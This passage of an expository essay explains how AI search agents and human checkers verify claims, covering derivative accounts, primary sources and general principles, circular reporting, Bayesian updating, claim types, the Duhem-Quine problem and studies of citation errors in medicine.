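# Summary, primary source or general principle: where an AI agent should check a claim

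## Claims, evidence and the three levels of checking

Verifying a claim means examining the evidence for it and then deciding whether to assert it, qualify it, reject it or leave it open. People do this when they look up a train time or ask a second doctor, and AI agents now do it too. An AI agent is a large language model (a program trained on a vast body of text to produce more text) that can use tools such as a search engine many times before it answers. Someone who asks an agent whether a law is in force will often accept the answer without checking it, so it matters what the agent looked at before answering.

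To assert a claim is to state it flatly. To qualify it is to include its source or express doubt about it, as in "according to a 2019 guidebook, the museum closes on Mondays". Rejecting a claim requires evidence against it, not just a lack of evidence for it. If there isn't enough evidence either way, the claim stays open. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026), a test of how AI research agents handle weakly sourced claims, turns part of this into a rule. An agent may assert a claim if it has direct or verified evidence, may attribute a first-hand report to whoever made it, may use only hedged wording for a relayed report, and must mark its own inferences as inferences. The rule is a convention for one test, and it is stricter than ordinary speech, in which people often repeat second-hand facts without hedging. But it shows that verification concerns the support for a claim as well as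 its truth, so a lucky guess is still unverified even though it is true.

### Three kinds of evidence

The evidence available to a verifier is of three kinds: derivative accounts, primary sources and general principles. The kind at which the verifier stops is the level of checking. (Medicine has "levels of evidence" too, but those grade study designs.)

A derivative account is a text that reports or condenses evidence its author did not produce, such as a newspaper story about a council vote by a reporter who was not at the meeting. Encyclopedia entries and the snippets under search results are also derivative accounts. Derivative accounts typically go wrong by distorting what they report and by repeating one another. A synthesis is a derivative account that combines many primary sources by a stated method, as when a consumer magazine ranks washing machines by using a published formula to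 average several laboratories' results. Readers can use the formula to check what went into the ranking and how much each result counted.

A primary source is a record or report made by whoever observed, measured, decided or said the thing it describes. A till receipt, for example, is a primary source for what a customer paid for a coat. W3C, the consortium that sets technical standards for the web, maintains a formal vocabulary for recording where documents and data come from. Its definition of a primary source requires the author to have direct experience and knowledge of the topic, and adds that they must write "without benefit from hindsight". It is therefore doubtful whether a general's memoir written forty years after the battle qualifies. Readers who use primary sources typically go wrong by misreading them or by relying on a single unrepresentative record.

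A general principle is background knowledge that bears on a claim but isn't about the particular case: laws of nature, mathematics, typical behaviour, or base rates (how often things of a given kind happen). Someone who hears that a friend drove 600 miles in four hours can doubt it from arithmetic and the usual speed of cars, without asking for a fuel receipt. This kind of check takes almost no effort, and when it fails, it is usually because the case is an exception.

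Whether a document is a primary source depends on the claim being checked. A journal article is a primary source for what its authors reported but a derivative account of their raw data. A newspaper story is derivative on a council's vote but primary on what the newspaper printed. W3C's vocabulary therefore treats "primary source" as a relation between two items, not a type of item. Its example is Charles Joseph Minard's 1869 map of Napoleon's 1812 march in Russia. The map is not a primary source for the campaign, but Minard probably used the journal of a pharmacist in Napoleon's army, which would make the journal a primary source for the map. W3C acknowledges that deciding what counts as primary takes interpretation and should follow the conventions of each field. An agent therefore cannot tell the level of a page from its web address alone and has to consider which claim the page is meant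 to support.

The anchor of a claim is the evidence that would settle it for a competent examiner. For the claim that a train left late, the anchor is the operator's departure log. The kind of evidence needed depends on the claim, and it is not always a primary source.

The evidence root is the origin that a source's support for a claim traces back to. If three friends recommend a café because they all heard the same colleague praise it, their advice has one root and is worth little more than one recommendation. Sources that share a root are not independent, and the apparent corroboration when several sources repeat one origin is called circular reporting. Jiao and colleagues built test cases of this kind around invented subjects, so that no model could already know the answer. In one case, every page gives 1204 as the founding date of "Veramoor", but the chain of citations ends at a single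 anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing.

Tracing a citation one step back does not always expose the problem. In some of these cases two separate-looking chains, each with its own intermediate pages, meet only at the last link. Nor is independence enough by itself, since two unreliable witnesses who have never met are still unreliable. The wording of a page can also hide its place in the chain. "The harbourmaster told me" may introduce what Jiao and colleagues call testimony, a report from a source that established the fact directly. It may equally introduce hearsay, which in their usage has passed through at least one go-between who did not establish the fact. (Courts define hearsay differently.)

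### How a search agent checks a claim

An agent can stop before searching and rely on parametric knowledge, which is what a language model can state from training alone. The name refers to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Parametric knowledge is not a fourth level of checking, nor is it the same as general principles. A model may recall a principle, such as that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, or a particular fact from its training text, such as an engineer's birth date. The birth date has an evidence root like any other claim, but the model usually cannot name it.

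According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, Claude searches when a request depends on recent or changing information, such as news and prices, and answers without searching when it depends on established facts, mathematics or basic science. Models differ widely in how often they search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,000 user prompts to four models released between February and May 2026. GPT-5.3-chat, from the ChatGPT maker OpenAI, searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. The written instructions that companies give their models may explain part of the difference. When the researchers gave o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, a reconstruction of GPT-5.3-chat's instructions, it searched for 478 prompts, down from 634. That is still more than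 three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat, so much of the tendency to search comes from the model itself.

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the agent's options to three actions: search, fetch a page, or stop. If the agent searches, it writes a query and the search tool returns a ranked list. Each item has a title, a web address and a snippet, which is a short extract from the page. The lists are short. Amani and colleagues counted averages of 5 to 14 addresses per query across four chatbot services.

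The agent can stop at this list and answer from the snippets. A snippet is derivative even when the page behind it is a primary source, because software chose which lines to include. In Anthropic's worked example of a check that stops at the search results, the model is asked when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born. It sends one query, receives a Wikipedia article as the result and answers with a citation to it. That is probably enough for a birth date. But the answer also gives his birthplace as Petoskey, Michigan, and the cited excerpt ends before any place name.

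Opening a page is a separate step from searching. OpenAI's documentation lists searching, opening a page and finding text within a page as distinct actions, and Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* is a separate tool that a developer can leave out. Agents open pages sparingly. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, ran six agents on 830 hard questions over a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Depending on the agent, the median number of searches per question was 14 to 33, and the median number of documents opened was 1 to 3. Snippets made up 66% to 85% of the text the agents had to work with, and opened documents made up 2% to 16%. The snippets were long, however, at up to 512 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one), so an agent may often have found what it needed without opening anything.

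Yu and colleagues call it surface-level skimming when an agent relies on snippets but should have opened the sources, and premature stopping when it answers before collecting the evidence the question requires. One reason not to open every source is length. Anthropic estimates that an average web page takes up about 2,500 tokens and a research paper PDF about 125,000.

An agent that opens a page need not read all of it. The browsing tool in *DeepPlanner* (2025), a method for training research agents to plan, reads a page in segments, summarises what is relevant to the query and decides after each segment whether to continue. Later versions of Anthropic's tools let Claude write code that filters a page before the text reaches the model. The page may also be a stored copy. In a test on about 90 home pages that change often, *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) found that Anthropic's system used a copy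 more than an hour old for 65% of its answers and more than a week old for 7%. An old copy hardly matters for a claim about a 1998 treaty, but it can give the wrong result when an agent checks today's price.

A page that turns out to be derivative may link to its source, and the agent can then repeat the cycle with that source. An agent that starts from a news story needs this extra round to reach the study behind it. For security reasons, Claude's fetch tool opens only addresses that the user supplied or that earlier results contained, so the agent cannot guess the original's address and has to find a link to it or search for it. Agents that repeat the cycle many times and write up the result as a cited report are called deep research agents. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes their common design as a loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesising.

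The agent then has to judge what it has found, and it can go wrong even when it has the right document. In 36% to 52% of the failures that Liu and Zhu analysed, depending on the agent, the searches had already returned at least one of the documents that hold the answer. Some deep research agents add a second agent to review the draft. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reviewer often works from the same evidence as the writer. Such a reviewer can catch a contradiction in the draft, but it is unlikely to notice a source that the writer never opened.

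Citation is the last step of a check and does not record all of it. OpenAI notes that a model often consults more sources than it cites. Rasheed and colleagues think a complete log of queries and pages would not be enough either, because it would show what the agent did but not which evidence supports which claim. They want every key claim in a report to link to the specific evidence for it.

### Prior, likelihood ratio and posterior

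At each of these stopping points the agent needs some idea of how far the evidence so far should move it. Probability theory supplies three terms for this. The prior is the probability of the claim before the verifier looks at a new piece of evidence, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence: the probability of seeing it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The rule that connects them, Bayes' rule, is simplest in odds, where a probability of 10% becomes odds of 1 to 9:

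posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an agent is checking a claim that a certain restaurant has closed for good, and one in ten restaurants in the area closes in a given year. That base rate is a general principle, and it gives a prior of 10%. A neighbourhood newsletter then reports the closure. Suppose such a report would appear 60% of the time if the restaurant had closed and 3% of the time if it had not, perhaps because someone mistook a renovation for a closure. The likelihood ratio is 60 / 3 = 20. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 20 gives posterior odds of 20 to 9, which is a probability of 20 / 29, or about 69%. The agent should therefore qualify the claim rather than assert it.

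A second newsletter reports the same thing. If its editor found out independently and is equally reliable, the odds rise by another factor of 20, to 400 to 9, and the probability rises to about 98%. If the editor copies whatever the first newsletter prints, the two reports share an evidence root. The second report would then have appeared whether or not the restaurant had closed, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 69%.

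The same calculation applies to the anchor. Suppose the town's licensing office records a surrendered licence for 99% of restaurants that close and, by mistake, for 0.1% of those that stay open, and that its mistakes are independent of the newsletter's. If the record is there, the likelihood ratio is 990 and the probability of closure rises from 69% to above 99.9%. If it is missing, the ratio is about 0.01 and the probability drops to about 2%. Checking the licence record therefore nearly settles whether the restaurant has closed, whereas the newsletter could only make closure more or less likely.

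## What settles a claim depends on what it says

The licence record nearly settled the restaurant question because the likelihood ratio was far above 1 if the record contained the entry and far below 1 if it didn't. Any anchor works this way, so a competent examiner can stop looking after seeing one.

A claim's anchor, meaning whatever would settle it, depends on the specific claim rather than its topic. A restaurant's licence record can't show whether the food was good. An anchor may also be out of reach. An agent can work out that a sealed court file would settle a claim, fail to get the file, and tell the user both things. An original document is not the anchor of every claim, although some people hold that a checker should always read the original.

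### Claims that a record can settle

An agent should check a claim about what someone said or wrote against the recording or the text itself, because any retelling can change the wording. It also needs enough of the surrounding words to show what the speaker meant. But the recording doesn't settle whether the speaker was right. If a minister is recorded calling a bridge safe, an engineer still has to inspect the bridge to establish that it is. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a collection of 4,568 claims that journalists had checked, treats a person's position as a separate type of claim from a quotation. Its example is "Edward Heath opposed privatisation", about a former British prime minister. Politicians change their minds, so one quotation rarely settles a position, and an agent would need Heath's statements from the period in question.

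The text in force on the relevant date, including amendments, settles a claim about what a law or contract says, because that text creates the obligation. If the wording is ambiguous, the agent may also need a ruling from a court with jurisdiction. The text doesn't establish what people do, so a lease that forbids dogs is poor evidence that the building has none. *Towards Automated Factchecking* (Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues, 2018) describes a scheme for spotting checkable sentences, developed with the British charity Full Fact. One of its examples of a rule is that clinician-led organisations now take local decisions about commissioning services. That could describe the rules correctly but be wrong about who decides in practice.

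Nobody can rerun a single past event, so an agent should check a claim about one against a record made at the time, such as a departure log or security footage. Accounts from several independent witnesses may do instead. Recollections from years later are weaker evidence, even from people who were there.

An agent should check a recorded figure against the table published by the body that compiled it, and against that body's definition of what it counted. Schlichtkrull and colleagues cite a Nigerian presidential candidate who said "we have 21 million unemployed young men and women". To check this, an agent needs the country, the date, an age range and a definition of unemployment. The official table then settles what the official figure was. Whether that figure matches the number of young people who were really out of work is a separate question, which depends on how well the statisticians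 counted.

A record of one figure, combined with a general principle, can sometimes settle a claim about another figure. In an example from *AVeriTeC*, someone claims that half of a population group had received a vaccine by 1 February, and the evidence puts the share at 33% on 31 January. No source gives the figure for 1 February, but the share is very unlikely to have risen by 17 percentage points in a day. Language models are relatively bad at this kind of work. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), the plan for a fact-checking competition, has a separate task for numerical and temporal claims and cites studies in which models did worse on numerical claims than on others.

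### Claims that need more than one record

A general causal claim, such as that violent video games make children aggressive, can't be checked against a register. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* uses this example to show that a correlation can have other explanations. Gaming and aggression would also go together if aggressive children liked such games, or if bullying led to both. Settling the claim therefore requires comparisons that rule out these explanations, ideally experiments that assign people to groups at random. One experiment can mislead by chance, so where many exist, a careful synthesis may be a better check than any of the primary sources it covers. Medicine has formal rankings for such evidence.

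Claims about the cause of a single event are even harder to settle. *AVeriTeC* gives the example of a claim that the price of crude oil rose because of the Suez blockage. Price records can show that the rise followed the blockage, but no record shows what the price would have been without it.

Mathematical claims need a calculation or a proof, which a computer can sometimes check. The same encyclopedia article describes a shopper who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. Arithmetic is enough to show that the shopper did not buy six oranges. But checking whether the shopper bought two oranges and six apples requires the receipt, because one orange and eight apples would cost the same.

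A claim about how things stand now requires a recent record and a reason to think nothing has changed since. How recent the record must be depends on how quickly the subject changes. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) classifies questions by temporal stability, among other attributes. The date of the claim also matters. Schlichtkrull and colleagues note that nobody can check "Israel already had 50% of its population vaccinated" without knowing when someone said it.

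### Claims that something never happened

One good counterexample refutes a claim that something does not exist or never happened. Supporting such a claim is harder, because the evidence is a search that found nothing, and its value depends on how thorough the search was. Suppose a search would find a fraction *c* of the things it looks for and never produces a false hit. If the thing never happened, the search is certain to find nothing. If it did happen, the search still finds nothing with probability 1 − *c*. The likelihood ratio in favour of "never happened" is therefore

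1 / (1 − *c*)

The ratio is 20 for an archive that holds 95% of such cases but about 1.4 for one that holds 30%, so finding no cases in the smaller archive is very weak evidence that none exist.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues use the same reasoning, without the algebra, in their guidelines for annotators. One example is the claim that Kenya's Covid-19 curfew was the country's first nationwide curfew since independence. The annotators found no earlier one, but records of an earlier curfew might never have reached the internet, so the right verdict was "not enough evidence". Another example is the claim that India's central bank had banned one banknote and introduced another. An annotator first established that the bank posts all its official communications on its website, then looked there. If the website has no such announcement, that nearly settles the claim, because the bank would have posted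 a real one there.

Often nobody has evidence that directly contradicts a claim. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) discusses the claim that Covid-19 vaccines may kill sharks. Fact-checkers had no proof that no shark would die, so they rebutted the assumptions behind the claim instead. Such a rebuttal removes the reason to believe the claim, but it shows that the claim is false only if the claim could not be true without those assumptions.

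### Typologies from fact-checking research

Existing typologies cover only some types of claim. In the 1,000 test claims of *AVeriTeC*, 69.8% concern an event or a property, 21.8% a number, 11.9% a cause, 7.7% a quotation and 7.0% a position. A claim can have more than one type. The dataset excludes predictions, opinions and claims that depend on analysing images, video or audio. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues instead assign each sentence to one of seven categories. Among 4,080 sentences from British political television, 9.9% stated quantities, 2.6% correlations or causes, and 1.9% laws or rules. Quotations and definitions went into a large "other" category.

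Neither scheme has a category for claims about mathematics, absences or the present. "Event or property" covers both a claim that someone attended a university and a claim that a country never had a curfew, although the two need quite different searches. The schemes also don't match each claim type to the evidence that would settle it. *AVeriTeC* records the fact-checkers' methods (written evidence for 88.0% of the test claims, consultation for 29.6%) but reports them separately from claim type.

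Other work uses different criteria. Wikipedia's essay on verifying different types of statement, which is advice from some editors and not policy, focuses mainly on how contentious a statement is. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) rates source suitability with a grid of ten subject domains by six kinds of publication, so a medical question gets the same treatment whether the user wants a drug's approval date or its effect. A separate score compares the page's purpose with the user's intent, such as finding a fact or an explanation. This comes nearer to the anchor but still doesn't identify it. In *OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a method for training fact-checking agents, the agent receives a claim and a cutoff date and has to work out what kind of claim it is.

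### One sentence with five claims

Ordinary sentences often combine several kinds of claim, as in this invented example: "The regulator approved the drug in March because a trial showed that it halves deaths."

| Part | Kind of claim | Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator approved the drug | Past event | The regulator's decision or its register of approved drugs |
| It did so in March | Date of an event | The date on the decision |
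| It gave the trial as its reason | What someone wrote | The regulator's published reasons |
| The trial reported half as many deaths | Recorded figure | The trial's report |
| The drug halves deaths | General causal claim | All the relevant trials, taken together |

Even the date needs care, because a regulator may sign a decision on 28 March and announce it on 2 April, and a news story may give only the announcement date.

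When a claim says that a regulator approved something because of a trial's result, "because" can refer to the regulator's stated reason or its real one. The regulator's published reasons show what it stated. The trial report can't show this, however good the trial was. If the regulator had relied on evidence of shorter hospital stays instead, the claim would be false even if the approval, its date and the trial's result were all correct. A claim about the regulator's private motives would need other evidence, such as minutes or internal emails, and might remain unsettled.

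The word "showed" covers both what the trial reported and what the drug does. Suppose the trial had 500 patients in each group, and 10 died with the drug and 20 without it. The report is then a perfectly good anchor for the claim that deaths were half as common in the treated group. The usual 95% confidence interval, a range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, is

exp( ln 0.5 ± 1.96 × √(1/10 − 1/500 + 1/20 − 1/500) )

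or about 0.24 to 1.06. The true effect could be a cut of three quarters or a slight increase in deaths. An agent that had read the report and nothing else could assert the trial's result but would have to qualify the drug's effect.

A long sentence is also less likely to be true as a whole than any of its parts. If each of the five parts independently had a 95% chance of being true, the whole sentence would have a 0.95⁵, or about 77%, chance. *AVeriTeC* splits compound claims where it can. When it can't split an "X because Y" claim, it labels only the causal link. That is convenient for a dataset, but a patient asking about this drug would want to hear about the parts.

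A check of a whole sentence can miss one false part among several true ones. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives two versions of a claim about a gene variant in nerve cells, one true and one false, that differ only in the word "delaying" or "causing". A program accepted both when it judged each version as a whole, but identified the false one when it judged the parts separately.

But splitting a claim is likely to help an agent only if it then finds the right evidence for each part and judges the parts well. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) divided 399 complex claims from Twitter posts about breaking news into 1,169 parts. They had a language model judge the true-or-false claims and scored it by macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each verdict equal weight and runs from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.564 without splitting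 and 0.627 when given separate evidence for every part and the correct verdict on each. When the researchers instead repeated the evidence for the whole claim after every part, it scored 0.587, a gain too small to rule out chance. The verdicts on the parts revealed much of the answer. Without them, the model scored 0.549 with separate evidence, slightly worse than with no splitting at all.

### Hard cases

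A claim's type isn't always clear from its wording. One of Full Fact's example sentences reports that, according to the IFS (the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research body), school funding will have fallen by 5% by 2019 because of government policies. The IFS's publication would settle whether the IFS wrote this, but the sentence also contains a forecast and a causal claim, and Konstantinovskiy and colleagues class it as a prediction. *AVeriTeC* tells annotators to remove phrases like "she says" unless the question is whether she said it. So the type can depend on what the person asking wants to know, and an agent that can't tell should probably answer both questions. Conditionals can also be misread. "If the factory closes, 200 people will lose their jobs" does not assert that the factory will close, so a search for news of the closure would not check the claim.

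If the original is lost, nobody can check a claim against it. If a fire destroyed a parish register, two copies made independently from it can still establish what an entry contained, but a single later transcript supports only a qualified answer. An original can also exist but be out of an agent's reach. Seo and colleagues tried to download every page that ten AI models had cited and retrieved only 58.3% of the addresses, partly because forums and question-and-answer sites blocked automated visitors. An agent that can't reach the original should not treat the best available copy as the original.

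Self-reports are hard to check because often only one person has access to the facts. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues exclude "I woke up at 7am today" from their checkable claims because evidence isn't readily available, and they treat "I can't save for a deposit" the same way. Yet bank statements would largely settle whether someone can save. A headache has no comparable record, so the person's own report is about the best evidence available. An agent can state as fact that the person reported a headache, and attribute to them the claim that they had one.

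Institutions sometimes disagree about what a word means. Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) points out that "Brutus killed Caesar" would be false if the facts had been different, but also if "killed" had happened to mean "begat". Suppose a council counts as homeless only people who sleep outdoors, while a charity also counts people in hostels, and the council's figure falls while the charity's rises. Each figure can be checked against a good source, but more searching won't settle whether "homelessness fell" until someone picks a definition. The agent should state the definition in its answer or give both figures.

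### Whether any single item can settle a claim

A more general objection to the idea of an anchor comes from Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher at the turn of the twentieth century. He argued that a hypothesis yields predictions only in combination with assumptions about instruments, surroundings and other theories. If a prediction fails, the experimenter learns that something in the combination is wrong but not which part.

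Duhem's example was an experiment by the physicist Foucault on the speed of light. The theory that light consists of particles implied that it would travel faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. Foucault's result favoured the wave theory. Duhem denied that this refuted the particle theory, since the mistake might lie in some other assumption about how the particles behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* point out that Foucault actually observed a greenish spot of light to the right of a whitish one, so any conclusion about the speed of light depended on interpretation.

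Quine extended the argument from physics to all knowledge. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* he held that experience tests our statements about the world "only as a corporate body", never one at a time. For the licence record to show that the restaurant closed, the clerk must have entered the right premises and the agent must have read a genuine page. Someone determined to believe that the restaurant is open can always suppose that the clerk made a mistake.

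It is also not always obvious which assumption is wrong when a prediction fails. When Uranus departed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory, gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, and found Neptune. They also proposed an extra planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but that planet did not exist, and Einstein's theory of general relativity later explained the orbit.

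An anchor still settles a claim relative to assumptions that are not in dispute. Duhem himself described the physicist as relying on theories "accepted by him as beyond dispute". People who disagree about whether a restaurant has closed normally agree that the licensing office keeps decent records, and if they do, its record settles the matter. If someone then points out that two restaurants in town have the same name, the assumption that the record refers to the right one becomes a claim that needs its own anchor, which might be the address on the licence.

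Evidence can also bear much more heavily on a claim than on the assumptions behind it. Elliott Sober's *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem* (2004) describes a hypothetical patient who tests positive for tuberculosis with one of two kits, but nobody knows which. One kit gives a positive result for 997 in 1,000 people with the disease and 2 in 1,000 without it. For the other kit, the numbers are 990 and 5. The positive result favours tuberculosis by a factor of about 499 or 198, depending on the kit. But it reveals little about which kit the doctor used. It favours the first kit by a factor of only 1.007 if the patient is ill, and the second by a factor of 2.5 if not. This refutes the claim that evidence must bear equally on a hypothesis and its background assumptions. The example works because the error rates are known, which is more often true of tests and registers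 than of new theories in physics.

Dethier (2019), in *How to do Things With Theory*, goes further and treats background assumptions as tools that need to be reliable rather than premises that need to be true. On this view, an agent doesn't need to prove that the licensing office never makes mistakes, but it does need some idea of how often it makes them.

The philosopher Larry Laudan replied to Quine that being able to hold on to any belief does not make it reasonable to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article objects that, on Quine's view, the principles of good reasoning are themselves open to revision, so Laudan cannot take them for granted. This hardly matters for most everyday checks, because the agent and its user share those principles. It matters more when people also disagree about which record-keepers to trust, as when two parties to an election each reject the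 other's count. A record is still an anchor if someone merely refuses to accept it, but if they give a specific reason to doubt it, it stops being one until someone has checked that reason. If competent examiners still disagree about the record after that, the claim stays open, and the agent can at most set out what would follow if each side's count were right.

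## Second-hand accounts and how errors enter them

An agent that can't or doesn't consult a record relies on what someone else wrote about it. That account can be wrong even if the record is right and the writer honest. Many of the errors come from shortening. Suppose a study reports that men over 60 in two Danish towns who drank more coffee had slightly fewer falls, and suggests that coffee may be the reason. A newspaper has room for only a few words, so its headline is "Coffee prevents falls". The headline omits the sex, age and location of the people studied, which widens the claim to everybody. It also omits "may" and presents an association as a cause. A reader can't recover the missing words from the headline because nothing in it shows where they were.

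Other errors are slips in copying. One medical paper referred to "42 patients" where its source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) takes this example from the first study of the problem. Both versions look plausible, so only someone who opened the source would notice the error.

Writers also copy references without opening the sources. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* describes how an author may learn about paper A from paper B but cite only A. Readers then assume that the author read A, and they don't see that the information came through B. A University of Bergen talk announcement about the work of anthropologist Ole Bjørn Rekdal describes the practice as time-saving and "hard or impossible to expose".

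Repetition can spread a number that never had evidence behind it. In *Scientific telephone*, Drotos, Larson and McMullin (2024) traced an estimate of how much of the world lichens cover to a 1987 publication that was not peer-reviewed and gave no evidence for it. They found the figure in 76 academic articles and 37 times in popular media. Some authors gave no source, and some changed the number or its context.

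### A simple model of retelling

Suppose a report is either yes or no, and each person who passes it on reverses it by mistake with probability *e*, independently of the others. Let *d* be the probability that the current version is right minus the probability that it is wrong. At the start, *d* is 1. A retelling keeps the version with probability 1 − *e* and reverses it with probability *e*, so it multiplies *d* by 1 − 2*e*. After *k* retellings *d* is (1 − 2*e*)^*k*. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the report is right with probability

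½(1 + (1 − 2*e*)^*k*)

If *e* is 0.1, the report is right with probability 0.756 after three retellings. In 72.9% of cases nobody makes a mistake, and in another 2.7% two people do and their mistakes cancel out. The likelihood ratio of the report falls from 9 after one retelling to about 3 after three. After ten retellings the probability that the report is right is 0.55, little better than a coin toss.

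Real errors cancel less often than this. A date can be wrong in many ways, so a second mistake rarely restores the right one. Lost qualifiers stay lost, since nobody who reads "coffee prevents falls" will put the "may" back without opening the study. If each writer drops a qualifier with probability 0.1 and nobody restores it, it survives ten retellings with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. As the retellings increase, that probability tends towards zero rather than a half.

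The model also assumes that mistakes are independent, although journalists who all want a striking headline will tend to err the same way. It assumes that the original was right, and it leaves out the choice of what to retell, which probably favours surprising claims. On the other hand, a writer who goes back to the original resets the count to zero, and one who knows the subject may notice a mistake.

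### Schum's analysis of chains

David Schum, an American scholar of evidence, treated the problem more fully in *The Evidential Foundations of Probabilistic Reasoning* (1994). He separated an event from the report of it and asked how strongly the report supports a conclusion that depends on the event. In this process, called cascaded inference, the reasoner infers the event from the report and the conclusion from the event, and can lose some certainty at each step.

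Suppose an agent wants to know whether a bridge is unsafe, and a colleague of the inspector writes that the inspector found a crack. Let *a* be the probability that the inspector finds a crack if the bridge is unsafe, and *b* the probability if it is safe. Let *h* be the probability that the colleague reports a crack if the inspector found one, and *f* the probability if the inspector didn't. If the colleague's message depends only on what the inspector found, its likelihood ratio is

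[*ah* + (1 − *a*)*f*] / [*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.01, the inspector's own notes of a crack would multiply the odds that the bridge is unsafe by 90. With *h* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.05, the colleague's message multiplies them by only about 15. If a third person passes the message on with the same error rates, the figure drops to about 8.

Nearly all of this loss comes from *f*, the rate of false reports. If the colleague forgets to mention half of all cracks but never invents one, *h* is 0.5, *f* is 0, and the ratio returns to 90. A source that often misses events but never makes them up is as good as the original when it does report something, although its silence is only weak evidence that nothing happened.

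Schum also distinguished three reasons a human source may be wrong. Witnesses may not believe what they say, may have believed what they expected or wanted instead of what their senses told them, or may have had too poor a view to tell. An honest blogger who misreads a chart and a salesman who lies about it both produce false reports, but an agent would look for different warning signs in each case. But an agent seldom knows *h* or *f* for the page it is reading.

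### How often medical papers misreport their sources

Medicine has the best figures on how often errors enter at a single link, when a paper cites a source. Since 1985, researchers have checked samples of citations in medical papers against the cited sources. Baethge and Jergas combined 46 such studies, covering 32,074 quotations, where a "quotation" is any claim that a paper attributes to a source, verbatim or not. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations are wrong (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%) and that 8.0% contain major errors, in which the paper seriously misrepresents its source. In one such case, authors wrote that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited sources that did not mention the condition.

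The total also includes secondary quotations, in which the cited paper took the claim from another source. These make up an estimated 5.3% of quotations. The claim may be correct, but the reader still has to go to that other source to check it.

The error rate has not changed noticeably since the 1980s. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) estimated a higher rate, 25.4%, from 28 studies, but the difference comes from how errors were counted. Many of the studies divided the number of errors by the number of references, although papers often cite the same reference more than once. After correcting for this, Baethge and Jergas get 17.0% for the older studies. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) made a similar correction and got 14.5%.

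Deciding whether a quotation is wrong takes judgement, but where two raters worked separately and reported how far they agreed, the agreement was good. Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study of the same kind could find an error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular set of papers. A journal's prestige barely predicts its error rate.

A claim backed by a wrong quotation can still be true, since other evidence may support it. But in an earlier study of psychiatric papers, Baethge judged only 5% of the wrong quotations to be negligible for the paper's message. If each link in a chain independently had an 8% chance of a major error, a claim would pass through three links without a major error 78% of the time.

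### A belief built out of citations

A literature can give a false picture even when most of its citations are fair, and checking one citation against its source can't detect this. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, looked for this problem by mapping every English-language paper in PubMed on a single claim. The claim was that the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, produce and are injured by β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease. The map contained 242 papers and 675 citations.

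Four influential experimental papers, all from one laboratory, supported the claim. Six others contained data that weakened or refuted it. In three of those, independent laboratories had examined a total of 35 patients. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in the rest, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten. Two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive ones, so other authors were apparently avoiding the findings rather than the researchers.

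Review articles spread the belief without adding data, and 95% of all the citation chains ran through four reviews by one research group. One paper said certain deposits "may represent early changes" but was later cited for a flat statement that the deposits come first. Another had found no β amyloid in three of five patients, yet three later papers cited it as confirmation. Greenberg also obtained nine research proposals funded by the US National Institutes of Health and found biased or invented support in eight.

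Greenberg did no experiments, so his study can't show that the claim about amyloid is false. It covers only one claim, which he chose because it mattered in his specialty, and a second reader checked only 17% of the papers. It therefore shows that citation can create this kind of authority but not how often it does. An agent that followed the most popular citations back to their sources would have found real experiments that supported the claim, and would have had to search separately for the contrary results.

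### From the abstract to the headline

The shortening can start within the original paper. Researchers write the abstract themselves, so it isn't a derivative account, but it leaves out much of what they found. In *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, Boutron and colleagues (2010) went through 616 reports of randomised trials from December 2006 and selected the 72 whose main result was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily explain it. They looked in these for "spin", wording that stresses the treatment's benefits anyway or draws attention away from the main result.

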